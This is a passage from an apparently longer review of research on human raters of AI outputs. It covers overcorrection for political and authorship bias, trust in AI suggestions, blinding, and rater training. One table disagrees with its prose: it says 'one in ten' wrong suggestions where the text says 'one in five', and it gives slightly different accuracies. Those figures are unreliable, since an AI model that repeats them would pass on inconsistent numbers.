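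A developer would need to know which explanation is right before using such judgements to adjust a model. If Democrats overcorrect and Republicans exaggerate the slant, both groups' judgements will lead the developer to move the model too far to the right, and their agreement will look like strong evidence for the change.

### Rejecting an AI's correct suggestions

Many annotators now check AI-suggested labels instead of labeling from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people, who each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had prepared them themselves and put errors in some, such as a value from the wrong year.

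Beck and colleagues define "overcorrection" as the share of correct suggestions that people reject, and "undercorrection" as the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. The experiment shows what happens when people distrust a source, but these measures can't show whether people overcorrect for their politics.

About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes rejected more of the correct suggestions, but they also accepted fewer of the wrong ones and were more accurate overall. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the scores were wrong, so distrust was justified more often than not. Suppose a sceptic rejects 40% of correct suggestions and accepts 25% of wrong ones, while an enthusiast rejects 30% of correct suggestions and accepts 40% of wrong ones. With four in seven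 suggestions wrong, the sceptic would judge 69% of them correctly and the enthusiast 64%. With only one in five wrong, the sceptic would judge 63% correctly and the enthusiast 68%.

| Annotator | Accuracy when four in seven suggestions are wrong | Accuracy when one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 69% | 62% |
| Enthusiast | 64% | 69% |

Sceptical raters are better annotators only when the AI is often wrong. A developer who chose sceptical raters because of this experiment, then had them label the outputs of a much more reliable model, might get worse labels.

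When participants had to type in the right value for every suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. If a rater had to explain only the scores she adjusted for her own bias, she might likewise adjust fewer scores. The raters in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to justify every choice, so they couldn't avoid that work by choosing differently.

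People who spent longer on the task were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues suggest that people who look at a table for a long time may begin to see errors that aren't there, or may flag more when they are unsure. In the wiretap study by Sommers and Kassin, the participants who showed signs of overcorrection were also the more thoughtful ones. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nobody assigned the annotators to work slowly and the two tasks have little in common.

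Some wrong rejections had nothing to do with distrust. The figure suggested for one company, BlackBerry, was correct, but only 21% of participants got the answer right. To recognize it as correct, they had to understand the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Counting every rejection of a correct answer as bias against AI would therefore overstate that bias.

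### Following biased hiring advice

An AI's advice can be biased, so people who see it have to decide how far to trust it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Each time, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified: two White men and two men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

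Participants first chose candidates without advice, then saw advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. The severely biased system recommended only candidates from one group. The table shows how often the system and the participants favoured White candidates.

| Advice | System, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | System, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
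|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that participants copied a system's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted only when it was extreme. Even with the severely biased system, they favoured its preferred group 85% to 91% of the time. For high-status jobs, they would have favoured White candidates 49.3% of the time without advice and 100% of the time if they had always followed it, a difference of 50.7 points. The severely biased system moved them 41.1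 points. They therefore resisted at most about a fifth of its influence, and some of that apparent resistance may have been carelessness or a liking for particular candidates.

It is also unclear whether participants resisted severe bias more than moderate bias. If people followed any advice 90% of the time, whoever it favoured, then with a system that favours White candidates in 73.7% of cases, they would favour White candidates about 69% of the time (0.737 × 0.9 + 0.263 × 0.1). Participants actually did so 75.0% of the time, about 6 points more, but the experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. In low-status jobs, a 6.1-point difference between participants and the moderately biased system was not statistically significant.

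Participants didn't know that the study was about bias. Wilson and colleagues had told them only that it would compare the AI's recommendations with people's and test whether the AI's recommendations made decisions more efficient. Without a warning about bias, participants undercorrected heavily. Raters who see a model's suggested score before giving their own might do the same.

#### A bias test before the task

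One result in this experiment comes closer to overcorrection. Some participants, chosen at random, took an implicit association test before they saw any candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it afterwards favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took it first, this difference was smaller or reversed. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%.

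Taking the test first may have made people suspect themselves of prejudice and correct for it. If so, the reversals could be overcorrection, since the candidates were equally qualified. But the evidence is weak. The order of the tasks changed the effect of job status overall (p = .006), but none of the comparisons between particular groups was significant. Nobody asked participants to correct for prejudice, and they may instead have guessed what the study was about.

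University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the same result as a 13% drop in bias and suggests that companies could use such tests in training. But the figure measures a change in how often people chose certain candidates. Choosing Black candidates more often for high-status jobs reduces bias only until the two groups are chosen equally often, and any further increase is bias in the other direction.

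Wilson and colleagues also looked at participants who said that the AI's advice was unimportant to them. These participants' choices differed by only 4% on average from those made without advice when the severely biased system matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. They may have been glad to follow advice that made them look or feel unprejudiced, which would fit the research on feedback to minority writers. The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

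### Warnings under the EU AI Act

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) analyses Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, including some used in asylum and criminal cases. Providers must enable these overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output, a kind of warning that the hiring participants never received. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and it is the only psychological bias that the Act names.

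Laux and Ruschemeier argue that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to overcorrect and give AI outputs too little weight. They also think the law may encourage this, because it refers to the danger of excessive trust but not of excessive distrust. A provider that wants to show compliance might therefore prefer a design that leads overseers to reject too many outputs over one that leads them to accept too many. The extra mistakes would harm both the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about, whose rights may suffer.

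This is a legal argument with no new data. The hiring experiment suggests that trusting AI too much is the larger problem when people receive no warning, so a warning might have to be very effective before overseers as a group overcorrected. The danger is greater for overseers who already distrust AI. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, sceptics rejected more correct suggestions than other participants did, even without a warning. A general reminder could make them reject even more, though nobody has tested this. A researcher could give the reminder to a random half of overseers and count the good outputs they reject and the bad outputs they accept, using one system that is usually right and another that is often wrong.

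Outside an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether an overseer has overcorrected. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably reject the list as unfair, or accept it because the difference is small and so is the sample. European discrimination law also relies less on such figures than the provider does. No one can say that an overseer rejected too many lists unless the overseer, the provider and the courts agree on what makes a list fair.

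### Auditors whose findings are public

Political audits have the same problem, and their audience is more hostile. Andrew Hall, one of the three researchers behind the study of perceived slant, writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but has given no guidance on how to define or measure that bias. An auditor without a definition has to choose one, and critics can attribute that choice to her politics.

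The study of perceived slant shows how much an auditor's choice of emphasis can matter. An auditor with its results could accurately report that people see nearly all the models as left-leaning, that both parties saw this slant on 18 of the 30 questions, or that the models of two companies, Google and DeepSeek, were on average indistinguishable from neutral. These statements leave very different impressions. There is no reason to think that Westwood and colleagues chose their emphasis to protect themselves. But an auditor who feared that readers would call her a partisan Democrat might lead with the first statement, and one who feared being taken for a Republican might prefer the third.

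Westwood and colleagues chose topics that depend mostly on values, which makes it less likely that people mistook facts for slant. Hall told Harrison that he and his co-authors plan to study questions with clear factual answers, where people may see bias in a plain statement of fact. If they do, an auditor who wants to satisfy both parties might advise a developer to soften a correct answer, which would remove the appearance of bias but make the answer less accurate. Hall accepts that facts and principles should sometimes outweigh the public's perceptions.

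The claim that auditors overcorrect to protect their reputations is an inference, mainly from the friendship experiments. Participants in those experiments only imagined awarding a small bonus. Auditors often work in teams, have to show their evidence and may lose credibility if they exaggerate, which could make them more accurate. An auditor might also report a stronger slant because a client or an official wants her to, but that would be ordinary bias, not an attempt to correct for her own views.

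Researchers could adapt the comparison of public and private ratings suggested earlier to study auditors. They could give auditors with known political views the same mirrored pairs, have half sign public reports and the rest report confidentially, and require all of them to cite the answers each conclusion is based on.

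## Blinding raters to what they would correct for

Developers don't need to know how much raters correct for a fact if they can keep the fact from them. Suppose a rater admires the company behind one of two models and, worried that she will favour its answer, marks it down too far. If she cannot tell which model wrote which answer, she has nothing to add or take off. Her raw bias (b), her correction (c) and any shift for the sake of appearances (a) all drop out, which leaves:

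gap when she does not know = true quality difference + noise

With blinding, nobody has to estimate any of the three. Blinding also removes biases the rater would never have noticed in herself, which a warning may not do.

If we subtract this blind gap from the gap she produces when she knows, we get b − c − a, the total effect of her knowledge on the scores. Comparing blind raters with informed ones can therefore show which side the informed raters favour overall, but not how much they corrected or why.

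### Job applications without names

The best field evidence comes from hiring. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, report a trial with more than 2,100 Australian public servants from 14 agencies. Each read the same 16 invented CVs for a senior post and chose five for a shortlist. One group saw numbers instead of names. A second group saw eight women's names and eight men's, and a third saw the same CVs with the genders swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards.

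Hiding the names made women less likely to be shortlisted. It would have helped them if reviewers had been biased against women and corrected too little. Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV with a number, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. Both differences were statistically significant but small. With five places for 16 candidates, the average chance of selection was 31%, so if 2.9% is a relative change, a woman's name added less than one percentage point.

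Reviewers also favoured candidates from ethnic minorities when they could identify them, by 5.8% for men and 8.6% for women. The largest effect, 22.2%, was for an Indigenous woman, and it was the only minority result that was statistically significant.

The reviewers may have suspected themselves of prejudice and overcorrected, but they may also have wanted more women and minority candidates in senior posts. The public service had announced a gender equality strategy the year before, and Hiscox and colleagues interpret the result as a subtle form of affirmative action. Human resources staff, who favoured minority women by 41.4%, probably knew the diversity policy best but had probably also heard the most about unconscious bias, so their result fits both explanations. The reviewers also knew they were in a study, though excluding the few who might have guessed its purpose did not change the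 findings.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French trial, run with the public employment service, that found a larger effect in real hiring. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 62% accepted, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. An agent chose suitable applicants for each vacancy. The service then removed details such as name, address, gender, age and nationality from the CVs for a random selection of vacancies.

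Minority candidates, whom the researchers defined as immigrants, children of immigrants and people living in deprived neighbourhoods, did worse without names. The gap between their interview rate and other candidates' grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* gives early figures for each group's chance of an interview:

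| Candidates | CV with name and address | Anonymous CV |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

One explanation is that firms chose whether to take part. Those that volunteered were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined, so anonymous CVs may have stopped them from deliberately favouring such candidates. Anonymous CVs might have helped minority candidates at the firms that declined. The government nevertheless abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial, and J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that the effect of a compulsory scheme remains unknown.

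The other explanation is that anonymous CVs removed useful context. Minority candidates more often had gaps in their work history, and the volunteer firms seem to have held these gaps against them less than against other candidates. An employer who knows that someone comes from an area with few jobs may reasonably attribute a year out of work to the lack of jobs. If so, the informed employers judged more accurately and had not overcorrected. Blinding gives the true difference in quality only if the hidden fact has no bearing on quality.

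In both trials, people who could see candidates' identities favoured, or made allowances for, the groups that blinding was meant to protect, though neither trial proves that anyone overcorrected. Other employers have disfavoured such groups. Hiscox and colleagues describe a study of American orchestras in which auditions behind a screen made women 25% to 40% more likely to be selected. A developer therefore can't assume which way hiding a fact from raters will move their scores. It could find out by showing the fact to a random half of the raters and comparing the two groups' scores.

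### What developers can hide

A model's name and developer are the easiest facts to hide. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between answers from two unnamed models, discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. The paper also identified 64 private models from 10 providers by asking the models who they were. Raters who can chat with a model can ask the same question, so blinding is more secure when they see only finished answers.

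Developers can also hide the hypothesis. If the rent-control rater knows that a project is measuring political slant, she has a reason to watch for her own. She has less reason if the political answers are mixed in with recipes and computer code, and she is asked to judge quality in general. The developer could ask her at the end what she thought the project was about, much as the Australian researchers did.

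Other raters' scores can also bias her. If she sees that three colleagues gave her side's answer a low score, she might lower her own score to match, or decide they are prejudiced and raise it. Hiscox and colleagues list a similar bias in recruitment panels, whose members may keep quiet to preserve an apparent consensus. Collecting scores independently, as the *HelpSteer3-Preference* project did, avoids both reactions.

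### Ratings with and without an AI label

Most experiments on blinding and AI text have hidden whether a person or a machine wrote the text. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The 556 participants saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the intended style. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar comparison with online workers on three other tasks. In both experiments, some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's text.

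| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Rephrasing for readability | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising news | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

The texts were the same in every column, so the differences come from the labels. Swapping the labels raised the AI's share by 13.7 points in the literary experiment and by 32 to 37 points in the others. If any of these people tried to be fair to the AI, they corrected too little on average. The raters without labels slightly preferred the AI's text, but a developer who had shown them correct labels would have concluded the opposite.

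Both experiments have weaknesses. In the literary experiment, the label on the human passages named Queneau, so part of its appeal may have been his fame. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tested those only on language models acting as judges. Zhu and colleagues asked their unlabelled group to guess which text a person had written and then to choose one, which made those workers think about authorship. The literary experiment avoided this problem by not mentioning AI to its blind group.

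*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports that, across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, people rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped write it. The experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross, the business school of one of the researchers, so attitudes may have changed since.

A newer and much smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no clear penalty. Participants read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a 7-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 with no author line. None of the differences was statistically significant. But with 254 people in the analysis, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so the 0.2-point difference between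 the labels may be real.

The label's effect also varied with readers' opinions of AI. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as human-written, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference. Each standard deviation of enthusiasm for AI raised willingness to recommend by 1.17 points for stories labelled as AI-written and by 0.39 points for those labelled as human-written. A developer who hides authorship therefore removes a source of disagreement among raters, even if the label has no effect on average.

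Labels may matter less for other kinds of judgement. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which political messages shifted readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and an AI label did not stop the messages from persuading them. Readers may rate a text lower because they think AI wrote it and still accept its argument.

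Raters who compare two chatbots already know that machines wrote both answers, so the models' names matter more to them. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own output 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with correct labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that experiments with real model names cannot separate a model's preference for its own work from the effect of its reputation. Only reputation could affect human raters in the same way, and these experiments don't show how large that effect would be.

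### Recognising a model by its style

A rater who recognises a model's style knows what the developer tried to hide. Suppose she always guesses which of two answers came from the company she admires, and treats her guess as certain. If p is the share of guesses she gets right, then:

average residual bias = (2p − 1) × (b − c)

At p = 0.5, her wrong guesses cancel out her right ones, so the average bias is zero, although each guess still makes an individual score less accurate. At p = 0.9, 80% of the bias remains.

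The workers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues guessed at close to chance. They were wrong about 50% of the time on rephrasing and persuasion and 43.1% of the time on summaries. That makes p 0.569 for summaries, so about 14% of the bias would remain.

Language models are far better at recognising who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hiding names from a language model judge may therefore achieve little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own even without names. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 8% on average, and the reduction was statistically significant for only one of the eight. The researchers think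 the judges were responding to features such as style and formatting.

People who read AI outputs every day might also learn to recognise them. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that annotators usually preferred human writing when they could identify it and otherwise tended to prefer machine writing. On Russian news, one annotator identified every text correctly and favoured the human ones, while two less accurate annotators favoured the machine-written ones. The number of annotators is very small, and people who are good at spotting machine text may simply have different tastes.

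Recognizing an answer as AI-written does not always lower its rating. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

Developers can ask raters to guess the source after scoring, but the guesses need careful interpretation. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, reports that people tend to attribute works they like to humans. A rater may likewise guess that a poor answer came from a machine because she disliked it. To find out whether the dislike or the belief about the source came first, a researcher would have to change one of them, for example by giving some raters a false label, as the experiments with swapped labels did.

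### When the answer reveals its side

A developer cannot hide the rent-control rater's own politics from her. Removing the model's name doesn't help, because she can still see which policy the answer recommends. The developer can only make it harder for her to compare the two sides or tell which side she is judging.

Showing the two halves of a mirrored pair to different raters prevents either rater from adjusting one score to match the other. But a rater still knows which side the answer favours, so she can mark it up out of sympathy or down out of caution. In the Australian trial, each reviewer saw only one gender's version of each CV, and reviewers as a group still favoured women.

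Splitting pairs also takes many more raters, because some people score everything more strictly than others. Ratings in the experiment by Todasco and Cesare had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that spread, detecting a gap of 0.3 points 80% of the time would take about 340 raters for each half of the pair, or 680 in all. If the same people scored both halves and their two scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 100 would be enough. Split pairs can show how a group of raters treats the two sides, but not which individuals overcorrect.

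A developer can also split the judgement among several raters. One might check whether a cited study reports the figure in the answer, while another judges the clarity of a paragraph in which "the policy" has replaced "rent control". This should work best for narrow factual checks, where the rater may never learn what the answer recommends. It works less well when the fact itself reveals which side the answer takes, as a fall in housebuilding probably would. A rater who checks whether the answer leaves out the best objection also has to read all of it, and will then know which side it takes. No experiment described here has tested whether dividing ratings reduces overcorrection.

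Delayed disclosure lets people judge first and learn the sensitive fact afterwards. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants read a text and answered five questions about their impression of its author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text an AI had written or edited, asked the same questions again and invited them to explain any changes. A developer who withheld model names until after the first rating would get a blind score and an informed one from the same person. However, raters who are asked the same question twice may think they are expected to change their answers, so a control group should also rate twice without learning anything new.

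Scoring blind first helps only if that score counts. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that anonymous applications may only postpone discrimination until the interview, when employers meet the candidates. Similarly, a rater who can overwrite her blind score once she knows the model can bring back both her bias and her correction. The developer should keep the first score and record any revision separately. For political answers, the rater could score the background section before she reads the recommendation, but in many answers the political side is clear from the first sentence.

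### When raters need the hidden fact

The French employers may have judged candidates less accurately because they lacked relevant information, and blinding can cause the same problem for raters. Someone who scores medical advice may need to know whether it was for a doctor or a patient. The annotators who learned the probable dialect of a tweet may have understood the tweet better as a result. Whether a fact is relevant also depends on the question. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style, and the answer should not depend on who wrote the passage. But a reader who wants to know whether a memoir is sincere has good reason to ask about its author.

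Some auditors are trying to find out which model produced an output, which blinding would hide. A company may sell access to one model but run another. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to check by asking for one-word answers, such as the name of a colour or a fruit, and comparing them with the usual answers of 94 known models. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time. Of 96 services checked, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, one had substituted another, two remained unresolved, and one may have differed only in its settings.

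An auditor checking whether a seller provides the model it claims to could first record which known model the answers match best, and only then look up the claimed name. Neither distrust of the seller nor worry about being unfair to it can affect the match she has already recorded.

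## Instructions, written standards and rater training

Developers cannot hide the rent-control rater's own opinions from her, so they have to tell her what to do about them. They can ask her to be unbiased, warn her about a particular bias or give her a standard to apply. Each leaves her with something different to work out for herself:

| Type of instruction | Example | What the rater must still work out |
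|---|---|---|
| Be unbiased | "Score every answer objectively." | Whether she has a bias, where it comes from, its direction and its size |
| Beware of this bias | "People often score answers they agree with too high." | Whether this is true of her, and by how much |
| Apply this standard | "Take off two points if the answer gives reasons for only one side." | Whether the answer gives reasons for only one side |

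In the flexible correction model, a general instruction gives a rater no guidance on t, the bias she believes she has. A specific warning suggests the bias's direction but usually not its size, so a rater with a raw bias of 0.8 points might still subtract 0.3 or 1.6. A written standard names observable features that decide the rating, so she can apply it without estimating her own bias. Her politics may still affect whether she notices a feature, but they have less influence on the score.

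### General and specific warnings

*The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (Axt, 2017) compared a request for fairness with a warning about a specific bias. Participants made admissions decisions in a task where people tend to favour physically attractive applicants. Four well-known methods reduced this favouritism, and each combined a request to be fair with a warning that applicants differed in a way that should not matter. When Axt tested the request and the warning separately, only the warning reduced the bias.

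*Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) reports seven preregistered studies in which more than 7,000 participants selected members of an honour society based on academic credentials. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (r = .095) but barely affected the other (r = .006). Listing many possible biases, or warning of bias without naming a kind, did not consistently reduce bias.

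The named warning had a reliable but very small effect, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in bias among participants (r²). On average, then, participants in this task undercorrected, though a few could have overcorrected.

The instruction in the persuasion experiments by Petty and colleagues also named the source of bias, and it reversed students' judgements. Those students had only one speaker to think about and could easily see why they might dislike him. People who assess a series of applicants may find it harder to notice how a face affects each decision. If this explains the difference, a warning that names the source of bias is most likely to cause overcorrection when the bias is obvious, as it might be for a rater reading an answer about her favourite cause.

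Some specific warnings do not reduce bias at all. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe a study of hypothetical criminal sentences. The researchers told participants that a trustworthy-looking face does not predict how someone behaves and warned them not to use it, but participants relied on faces as much as before. In another study, people read an example of overconfidence and an instruction to do everything they could to avoid it, but they were just as overconfident about their answers to trivia questions.

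Axt and To suggest that people want to avoid these biases but don't know how, and that a useful warning would need to state the size of the bias as well as its direction. A developer could tell supporters of rent control that they favor their own side by 0.8 points on average. But a supporter who favors it by only 0.1 points and subtracts 0.8 would end up biased against it by 0.7.

### Ignoring faces and considering the opposite

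Other instructions change how people reach a judgement instead of asking them to adjust it. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) compared six methods in two experiments with 6,292 participants after exclusions. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants. Without any of these methods, participants held attractive applicants to a lower standard.

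Only two methods worked in both experiments. One was a plan to ignore applicants' faces, which removed nearly all of the difference in standards in the first experiment and just over half in the second. The other was a four-second delay before participants could answer. The delay raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.4% in the first experiment and from 66.3% to 69.1% in the second, but it did not make participants' errors less lopsided. None of the methods reversed the bias on average.

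The plan to ignore faces works more like blinding than correction, so it shouldn't lead to overcorrection. But the rent-control rater can't ignore which policy an answer recommends. A delay would be easier to adopt, especially for raters who work quickly, though nobody in these experiments rated AI outputs.

Axt, Yang and Deshpande also asked 902 other people to predict which methods would work. Their favourite method, writing down one's criteria in advance and explaining why they mattered, had no reliable effect. Fewer than 1% identified the two methods that worked. A developer should therefore test an instruction on raters before relying on it, even if it sounds sensible.

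*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One of its experiments concerned new evidence on social issues. According to Axt and To, asking people to be "objective and unbiased" made no difference, but bias fell when people asked themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

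This question suits political ratings. The rent-control rater can ask whether she would accept the same quality of evidence from an answer against rent control, without estimating how biased she is. Whether she could still overcorrect depends on why the method works, and Axt and To list several explanations. According to one, people split the difference between their own judgement and the opposing one. Suppose the rater would favour her own side by b and imagines that an opponent would favour the other side by m. If she averages the two:

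residual bias = (b − m) / 2

If b and m are both 0.8, the residual is zero. But the studies of the bias blind spot found that people see more bias in others than in themselves. If a rater imagines an opponent with a bias of 1.6, she ends up 0.4 points against her own side. Another explanation is that considering the opposite makes raters less certain and moves their scores towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink the gap but not reverse it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking raters what score they think an opponent would give.

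### Training raters to avoid common errors

Employers have long trained managers to rate their staff. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, reviews rater error training, in which trainers defined typical rating errors, gave examples and told trainees not to make them. Two of the main errors are leniency, which is rating people too generously overall, and halo, which is letting a general impression of someone make their ratings for different qualities too similar.

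The training made ratings less generous and less uniform, as intended. Researchers assumed that the ratings had also become more accurate, but few checked. Walter Borman did in 1975 and found that halo had fallen but accuracy showed no clear trend. In 1980, H. John Bernardin and Earl Pence found that training could make ratings less accurate.

Stamoulis explains that trainees had learned a new response habit of giving lower and more varied scores, whether or not the employee deserved them. Suppose an employee deserves 6 out of 7 for punctuality, teamwork and quality of work. An untrained manager who gives three 6s is right. A trained manager who thinks that high, similar scores look biased might give 5, 3 and 4. Her ratings show less leniency and halo, but her unnecessary correction has made all three wrong.

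Trainees may also have worked out which scores the trainers wanted and given those scores. That would be closer to the strategic overcorrection of a rater who wants to look impartial.

A developer could cause the same problem by teaching raters that biased people score their own side higher. The rent-control rater might learn to give both sides equal scores or to alternate which side wins. If the answer in favour of rent control is a point better, equal scores are wrong by a point, even though her record looks balanced. This is an inference from research on employees, but it suggests that developers should test raters on pairs with a clear winner as well as on evenly matched pairs.

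Learning about biases also does not necessarily make people rate more accurately. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) compared several kinds of training among 85 students and 42 employees. Those who had studied rater errors knew more about them, but the ratings of an employee's work that came closest to the experts' were from people who had taken a combined programme that also taught observation and shared standards. The groups were small, with 15 to 19 students in each, so the comparison is only suggestive.

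### Training raters in a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what the scores mean. The trainer first defines the qualities to rate and describes the behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score on each. Trainees then score practice examples, and the trainer gives the correct scores and explains them. In some versions, the group also discusses where its scores differed from the correct ones.

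Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of this training. David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt (1994) found that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, and Sylvia Roch and colleagues (2012) found 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second. Roch and colleagues suggest that the estimates may differ because of differences in the number and size of the studies and in how they measured accuracy. Both estimates are far larger than the effect of naming a bias in the honour society studies, though the tasks and measures are too different for a direct comparison.

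Practice in rating seems to matter as well as the written standard. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, reports that a list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters, who might have benefited from seeing and discussing examples. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), on assessment in health professions education, recommends numerical feedback on practice ratings and discussion of the reasoning behind them.

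Research on favouritism has produced similar findings. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* tested 30 methods on more than 20,000 people, and only four reduced discrimination. According to Axt and To, the most effective was practice on new applications with immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct. Committing to specific criteria in advance also worked, whether participants or researchers wrote them. Axt, Yang and Deshpande got a conflicting result for self-written criteria, so the details of the exercise probably matter.

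An older experiment shows why it can help to set the criteria before judging. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) had people assess candidates for police chief who were either streetwise or well educated. Participants gave more importance to whichever strength the male candidate had. When they rated the importance of each strength before learning the candidates' gender, the difference between their evaluations of men and women was no longer significant. A rater of AI outputs could similarly treat evidence as the most important criterion when her side's answer has more of it, and switch to clarity when it doesn't.

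Feedback can also correct overcorrection without anyone diagnosing its cause. Suppose the rent-control rater gives a 4 to a practice answer that supports her own side, and the trainer explains that it deserves a 5 because it cites sound evidence and states the main objection. She learns that she was a point too harsh, whether she was compensating for her politics or holding her own side to a higher standard. Practice pairs should include both sides of an issue, since feedback on one side alone might teach her to raise or lower every score.

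Stamoulis found that this training improved accuracy overall, but found no sign that it mainly helped people with unusual standards, which researchers had once expected. Developers therefore have little reason to reserve it for raters whose standards seem unusual.

It is unclear how long the benefits of training last. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (2026), a review of training for medical examiners, found that short, structured courses were associated with more accurate scoring. But none of the studies it covered examined refresher courses, which institutions commonly require.

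### Written standards for political answers

Some evaluations of AI outputs have also replaced general questions with specific standards. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models answer questions about politics and current events. Wilde and colleagues based their guidelines on interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information, then revised the guidelines with other specialists until agreement stopped improving. They avoided asking evaluators whether an answer seemed "good" or "biased".

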